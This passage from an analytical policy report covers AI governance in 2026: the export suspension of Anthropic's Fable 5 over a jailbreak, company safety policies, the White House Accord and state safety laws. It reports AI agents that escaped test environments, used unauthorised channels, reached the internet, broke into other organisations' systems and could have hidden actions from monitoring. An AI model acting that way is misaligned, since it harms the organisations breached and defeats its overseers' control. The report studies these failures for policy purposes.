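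Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It relied on making successful attacks narrow or difficult and on monitoring use to stop them quickly. It said that treating a narrow bypass as grounds for recalling a model would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This argument is sound if the bypass was narrow, but it does not address Sacks's claim that this one was serious.

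The accounts of the phone calls on 12 June conflict as well. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the first call included no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

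The government's later conduct offers some evidence on these claims. It let Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, return first, but only to organisations it had approved, which is consistent with a concern about who could use the cyber capabilities. However, Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, singling out Fable 5 made little sense as a security measure. Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order, which encouraged suspicion that the government was punishing the company. This evidence doesn't establish how serious the weakness was, and a published technical assessment would be much better evidence.

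### Amazon's part

The "trusted partner" was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services. Fox Business reported that experts at Amazon and five other companies testing the release found the workaround. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised concerns with the White House before Lutnick sent his letter.

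Amazon neither confirmed nor denied this. A spokesperson said that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks", which leaves open whether officials approached Amazon or Amazon approached them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), faced questions about the call at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

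The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, because developers depend on a few of them for training, deployment and security monitoring. Amazon's reported role in June was smaller, since it gave a warning and officials made the decision. Its warning would still have carried unusual weight, because Amazon had invested in Anthropic and so had little obvious reason to exaggerate. However, it also had government customers to keep.

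Cloud providers can also affect a shutdown more directly, because they sell access to developers' models through their own platforms. A shutdown is complete only if they carry it out as well as the developer. Greenberg Traurig told clients to check whether any provider was still routing requests to the suspended models.

### Allies without access

Lutnick made no exception for friendly governments in the 12 June letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, in general terms, that the loss of the models stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. The UK government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but under the order its British staff would have needed an American licence to keep using the model.

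Allies may also have waited longer than ordinary customers to regain access. The June exemption for Mythos 5 went to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and when access widened on 1 July, it again covered only American organisations. Commerce no longer required a licence by then, so the remaining limit was on whom Anthropic served.

A foreign agency cannot base its plans on a tool that may become unavailable within hours and without explanation. The Cairo Review argues that such episodes make open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive because Washington has less discretion to interrupt their use.

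### A power without a settled procedure

The export order worked if judged on speed. Lutnick imposed the controls three days after the launch and withdrew them 18 days later. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the supporting argument that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later.

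That defence works best when a fair review follows quickly. Here the review was quick, but outsiders could not tell what standard it applied. Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A Republican member, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

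The terms on which Anthropic regained its models are only partly public. They included stronger safeguards and early government access, which ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* also reports. Lutnick's 26 June letter also recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without further detail. Under an export ban, Anthropic therefore gave the government roughly the cooperation that Trump's executive order had invited developers to offer voluntarily.

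On 26 June a second developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" while it and the government worked out a repeatable process. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

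Most critics wanted clearer rules, and some doubted that export law was the right tool. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing temporary category in the export-control list to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must create a proper framework if Washington intends to switch models on and off. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had made a similar proposal to let the government block dangerous deployments, with third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. The R Street Institute, a think tank, is more sceptical, arguing in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. This objection is strong for published weights but weaker for a hosted model, as Anthropic showed by completing its shutdown before midnight.

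No settled public procedure appears to exist in December 2026. The executive order's deadline of 1 August passed, and Conner pointed out that the government had still not published its framework as of October. Congress has not passed a law to replace it. Developers can follow an informal practice of showing officials a model early and agreeing with them on its first users, but they have no published threshold for when the government will block a release and no clear way to appeal if it does.

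## Company safety policies and the White House Accord

Without a government threshold for blocking a release, American developers mostly apply their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have written policies that define dangerous capabilities, the safeguards those capabilities require and who inside the company decides. Between July and September 2026, both companies disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had broken into other organisations' computers. The White House responded with a voluntary agreement under which developers arrange their own audits.

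### Thresholds and safeguards

Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds. The developer tests how much a model could help a determined attacker, and if the result crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

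OpenAI promises to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model at the High level. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, because such a model could cause harm before any customer uses it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers similar dangers and adds sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. Its most demanding threshold concerns automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation.

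In both companies, the people who judge the evidence work for the developer:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff |
| Role of the board | Receives each risk report, and must approve it if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose | A board committee oversees leadership's decisions |
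| Outside review | Compulsory only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information | When OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available |
| If a rival is less careful | Anthropic may proceed, but must explain its reasoning | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if this adds little overall risk, but must say so and stay more protective than the rival |

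Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission. The trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company concedes that no well-established organisations yet carry out such reviews.

### What Anthropic removed in February

Anthropic's earlier policy listed the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each capability level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it also committed Anthropic to pausing development. These commitments applied regardless of what other developers did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped them. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says in it that "we cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally."

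Anthropic cites competition as its reason for giving up the promise. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it argues, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so its decision was based on a forecast.

Anthropic retains one conditional promise to delay development. If it has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. It also took on new duties, including a public risk report every three to six months and a published list of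 safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use, which invites suspicion of a link. But the new policy's lead author says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had been pushing for the change for about a year. The post also defends the new reports and the move towards outside review, and argues that some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any developer's promises.

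The critics have a point about trust, though the old promise was never very secure, because Anthropic could always rewrite it. Its main advantage was that outsiders could have recognised a breach, which is much harder when a company promises to publish its reasoning and use its judgement.

### The agent incidents

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected and contained an AI agent that had broken into its systems. OpenAI investigated and reported in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. It later explained that they had communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model, so a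 rule about public release would not have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI's monitoring also had a serious gap. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had not monitored every test and training run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on their reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

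Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that in late July the company disclosed three break-ins by Claude models during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

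Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these abilities case by case. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

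In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, and this time had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments and found previously unknown software flaws. After making repairs, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

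Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found several new vulnerabilities when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the testers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those cases may vary a lot in severity, but their number makes it hard to treat the July incident as an isolated accident.

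### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's policy faced a second test on 7 August, when the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still planning the revision.

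OpenAI let some Astra training and testing continue under new security controls and paused the work that did not yet meet them. This arguably followed the policy, because the company had by then specified stricter controls. But it wrote those controls after the model existed and judged for itself whether they were good enough. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. It began releasing the model two days later but limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

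### Pressure from staff, executives and investors

Some of the pressure for a slower pace came from employees in the industry, who circulated a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Staff can be effective critics because they see evidence that outsiders don't. Anthropic's policy gives at least 200 employees the unredacted risk reports, allows anonymous complaints and rules out contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

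Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators embedded in each developer, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first of these and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could examine models and safeguards during training, which matters because the summer's break-ins happened during internal tests. President Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

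Coordination between competitors also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Developers may face claims that they have formed a cartel if they agree to slow down together, even though any developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

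Anthropic took on new investors on 19 November, when it listed on the Nasdaq and sold about $81 billion of shares. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) quotes Amodei promising to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said.

That promise will be expensive for Anthropic to keep. It has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with some $70 billion due within 12 months. That is slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The money from the listing could cover the $70 billion, giving Anthropic some room to pause, but a long pause would leave it paying for data centres while revenue from new models was delayed. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the company warned investors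 in its prospectus that AI could advance faster than oversight mechanisms.

### The one-page Accord

On 29 September President Trump signed an agreement with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's new term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

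1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of the controls.
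4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

OpenAI already had internal monitoring and a board safety committee, so the third layer, outside assessment, is probably the largest change for that company. Anthropic's policy had required outside review only in narrow circumstances. Under the Accord, each company should have an outside assessment whether or not its models have crossed a particular threshold.

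The Accord leaves the companies a lot of freedom. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The four layers do not require a company to publish the auditor's findings or to stop training if the findings are bad.

The Accord also has no legal force of its own. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the standards "morally binding" and said the companies understood that "they have to self-police". The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Until then, a company can withdraw without breaking any law, whereas Illinois will legally require audits from 2028.

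### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, could punish some broken promises under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC has often used Section 5 against companies that broke their own privacy and security promises. It would have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices.

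Suppose a developer announces that it has hired an independent auditor, and customers buy its product partly for that reason. If no such auditor exists, the FTC has a fairly strong case. The Accord would strengthen that case, because the signatories wrote that the controls would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. The case is much weaker if the developer hired a lenient auditor, or if its controls failed despite a real effort, because the Accord sets no test for what counts as "robust". A company that openly withdrew from the Accord would also be hard to accuse of deception about its later conduct.

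The remedy might be modest. The FTC usually resolves a first case of this kind with an order about future conduct, and can generally seek fines only if the company violates that order. The order could still matter to a developer, because it can require years of outside assessments and make a voluntary audit a legal duty.

It is unclear whether the FTC would want to bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that manages the Accord, and that task force reports to a president who prefers self-policing. But an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation the day after the signing, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic is now also subject to securities law. If it misleads investors about its safety controls, the Securities and Exchange Commission or shareholders could sue, although courts often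 dismiss claims based on vague assurances.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Ferguson, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk memorandum against Anthropic. At the time, El Cronista found nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. After the group's first meeting, Clayton claimed at least a supervisory role for it, saying it had set out "a protocol and path for making sure those Accords are implemented", as quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a partisan but directly sourced account.

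The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI. It asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Kupor said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they’ve done their work". In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that auditors could report to company boards while officials can still verify and enforce compliance. He pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as sources of legal authority.

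On 3 December the group met the signatories and agreed dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives in the White House's own words:

- **By 31 December 2026** the companies are to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". They are also to announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027** they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

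Awkwardly, auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they could measure a company against. If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement, the task force's report is due around 1 February, a day after the deadline for the board committees to meet. The task force will have little evidence by then on whether the audits work.

### Expertise, speed and competition

The best argument for self-government is that developers know their systems and can act immediately. OpenAI could trace the Hugging Face intrusion to particular models and cut off their tools without waiting for an agency to establish its legal authority. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The Commerce Department acted quickly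 against Fable 5, but that model was already on the market, and no federal agency has a comparable view of a developer's internal training runs.

That expertise did not prevent the failures. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI knew its models had caused it, and outside reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Developers may understand their models better than anyone and still put too little effort into finding particular problems. This is a reason to give outsiders access to the developer's systems, since a reviewer who sees only the company's report depends on the company having looked for the right problems.

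Competition weakens companies' incentive to look for safety problems, and it was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment. Companies also kept competing commercially through the incidents. In October, two sources told Reuters that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors before Anthropic's listing. OpenAI had also cut prices on its cheaper models.

Despite competition, OpenAI paused frontier training twice in about two months and accepted monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run trained models where it applies. It said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts told Fortune that the investigation alone probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Research and work on customer products continued during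 the August pause.

Both training pauses were short and followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company or soon would. They show that a developer will accept a short delay to fix a known fault, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for six months, while a competitor kept training, over a risk that had not yet caused harm.

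## American state laws and the fight over federal preemption

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the voluntary White House Accord by writing safety duties into law. California officials now also want the power to shut down a dangerous model. Congress could override these state laws, and the Trump administration has been asking it to.

### How one state reaches a nationwide product

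A state can regulate business inside its borders even when the company is headquartered elsewhere, so a developer that sells to Californians has to obey California's rules on those sales. California has more power over OpenAI and Anthropic because they are headquartered there. Training a separate model for each state would make little commercial sense, so a safety rule in one large state tends to shape the model that everyone uses.

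States can also set conditions for the AI companies they buy from. In spring 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom raised the standards for AI companies that sell to California's government. According to Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026), he also allowed the state to separate its approval of suppliers from the federal government's, apparently in response to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

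The Constitution limits what states can do to interstate trade, but the limit is fairly loose. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that forbids the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms are in other states. A state order to shut down a model would be harder to defend, since it could cut off users in all 50 states.

Congress has a stronger way to stop a state, called preemption, in which valid federal law overrides state law. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. A president cannot preempt state laws by executive order alone and needs an act of Congress or an agency rule that rests on one.

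### Duties already in law

California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage.

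California's law also covers risks from a company's internal use of its models. This is useful because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one. The state's copies of companies' assessments of these risks are exempt from its public records law, so officials may learn of a danger that the public doesn't know about.

| Law | Main duty | Who it covers | Who checks | Start |
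|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Attorney general, with penalties up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Sets up a framework for independent safety assessments | Independent verification organisations | State agencies | Agencies are speeding up implementation |
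| California AB 1405 | Sets standards of independence, transparency and integrity | AI auditors | A state registry | Agencies are speeding up implementation |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Attorney general, with penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
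| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit | The largest frontier developers | Independent auditors | Audits from 2028 |

Early drafts of both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside review, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that the requirement was removed before the governors signed them. Illinois kept the requirement. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also rewrote much of the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, Hashim reported at the time in *We're in the dumbest timeline*. A developer that complies in California has therefore done much of the work needed to comply in New York, although CSIS notes that the RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections found in most similar laws.

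SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that an incident generally has to involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to report a break-in that injured nobody, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed last summer.

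Penalties are another weakness. A $1 million fine means little to a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute, although a public finding that it broke a safety law would hurt it more. Enforcement also depends on an attorney general who is willing to act. In July, Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that a model release by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have violated SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

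### Private evaluators under public licence

A legislature that wants outside checks needs people who can carry them out, and few government agencies employ many. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the improvised licensing of Mythos, had earlier suggested using private bodies under government supervision. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that government authorise several such bodies and let each developer choose whether to join one. Developers that a body certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for harm) when customers misuse their models.

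If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could still sue the criminal but would probably have no claim against the developer.

Ball mainly argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Private bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so government would not have to guess the best method in advance. He also prefers oversight of the whole firm, because developers change their models almost weekly and legal thresholds for individual models go out of date. A private body could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

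Developers may choose the most lenient certifier. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, but Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are already "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers they hope to work for again. The liability shield also leaves some victims without compensation and removes one of the developer's reasons to prevent misuse. Ball could answer that developers earn the shield by meeting a higher standard, but this holds only if the certification is reliable.

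California has adopted private evaluation under public supervision, which was part of Ball's proposal. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. Verification apparently remains voluntary, as Ball proposed, because Newsom asked his agencies after signing the law how the state could make it compulsory. But the governor's summary of SB 813 mentions no protection from lawsuits, without which developers would have much less reason to volunteer.

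### California's plan for shutdowns and a research cap

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for the largest developers' models. In September 2026, after the agent break-ins, he ordered state agencies to reconsider both ideas. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November, as new evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that AI was speeding up the companies' own research.

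The report recommends that California license the evaluators and require their assessments throughout training and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state might assign evaluators itself, so that developers could not pick friendly ones. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days.

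California could also order a shutdown if a model posed an imminent catastrophic threat and the developer did not contain it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, and officials would have to lift it when the danger passed. The Commerce Department published no comparable standard with its order against Fable 5. A California order could still do similar commercial damage before a judge rules.

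The most novel recommendation in California's plan concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Wiblin, who supports the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that developers would report every quarter how they divide their compute. If the risk became unacceptable, the state could cap the share of compute used by AI systems doing AI research.

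The cap will be difficult to draft. Wiblin warns that developers could relabel the work unless the law defines AI research carefully. A cap on the share also does not limit the total amount of automated research, because a developer that doubled its compute could double that research and stay within the same percentage.

Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has moved towards supporting the plan. In September he would not commit to Newsom's measures (CalMatters, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026). On 19 November he promised to work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him saying that developers "do not get to grade their own safety". He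 named incident reporting and shutdown authority among his priorities but, as Wiblin points out, not the research cap.

Newsom wants to act sooner. On 23 November, he said his administration had drafted legislation and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Lawmakers return on 7 December, which leaves them about two weeks. According to Wiblin, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency bill would take effect on signing but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold enough seats, but they would have to stay almost united behind the strictest rules. A bill in a special session needs only a simple majority, but it would take effect about three months after the session ends.

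### The White House and Congress

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, arguing that developers should not need approval from 50 states. According to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, the order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and tie some federal broadband money to states' AI rules. The order called for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety and states' own use of AI.

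The task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations. The second argument is weak for frontier models, because hardly any federal regulation covers them. A year later, the task force has not stopped any of the three states' frontier laws. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York and Illinois are going ahead with theirs.

Congress has also been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 it dropped a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported in December that preemption was out of the annual defence bill as well. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years in a draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft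 became the FRONTIER Act in July.

The July bill offered more federal oversight in exchange for preemption. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, independent organisations would assess the largest developers every six months and send their findings to the Commerce Department. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the government could issue emergency orders against frontier models, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order. The federal government could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule would have made the June action against Fable 5 harder to repeat.

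The same bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. That ban would probably have covered California's shutdown power and research cap. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version, which Hashim and colleagues describe as setting a federal floor. If the final text matches that description, California could go further than Congress. The revision also adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy announced a separate bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act.

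Either bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, well short of two-thirds in either chamber. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that some sceptical Republicans might help, but reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

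### State experiments and a national rule

Supporters of a national rule worry about a patchwork of state laws, in which each state can define a model or an incident differently and a developer must follow every version. In a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters favours uniform standards over separate rules in 50 states. So far the burden looks modest, because the three states' laws resemble one another and exempt small companies from their main duties. A 2025 report for Newsom, covered in TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, argued that California could reduce the patchwork by giving other states a template to copy. The burden would grow if California and another state set different caps on automated research.

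Developers want some uniformity. Anthropic supported SB 53, but its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that federal standards remained important to avoid a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI did not endorse the bill.

The case for state experiments is that legislators do not yet know which rules work. CSIS argues that states serve as test beds, and Illinois may show whether annual audits find problems that company reports miss. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told ArcaMax that preemption would turn the current floor into a ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. The case against preemption is persuasive while Congress has so little to replace the state laws with.

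The case for state authority is less persuasive for the strongest powers, such as ordering a model shut down. An audit in Illinois doesn't affect other Americans' access to a model, but a shutdown order from California could cut off hospitals in Texas, whose patients have no vote in California. Federal officials also have classified intelligence about foreign threats that a state agency lacks. A national authority would be better placed to decide on a shutdown, if one exists and is willing to act.

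Preemption could also leave gaps that Congress did not intend. Some proposals spare "generally applicable" state laws, which do not single out AI. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) warns that courts may take years to decide what the phrase covers, which would leave some state lawsuits against developers in doubt. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, welcomed the July FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but asked Congress to keep state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready. Otherwise, developers could have no binding safety rules for months or years while a federal agency hires staff and writes regulations.

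## China's direction of privately owned developers

China's central government can overrule any province, so China has no dispute like the one between Washington and the American states. The government leaves most AI developers privately owned. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu began as start-ups, and Alibaba and ByteDance are private technology groups. The Communist Party and the government it leads direct these firms through permits, money and informal guidance. In 2026 they also began to restrict where the firms' technology, owners and staff could go.

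### Registering a public chatbot

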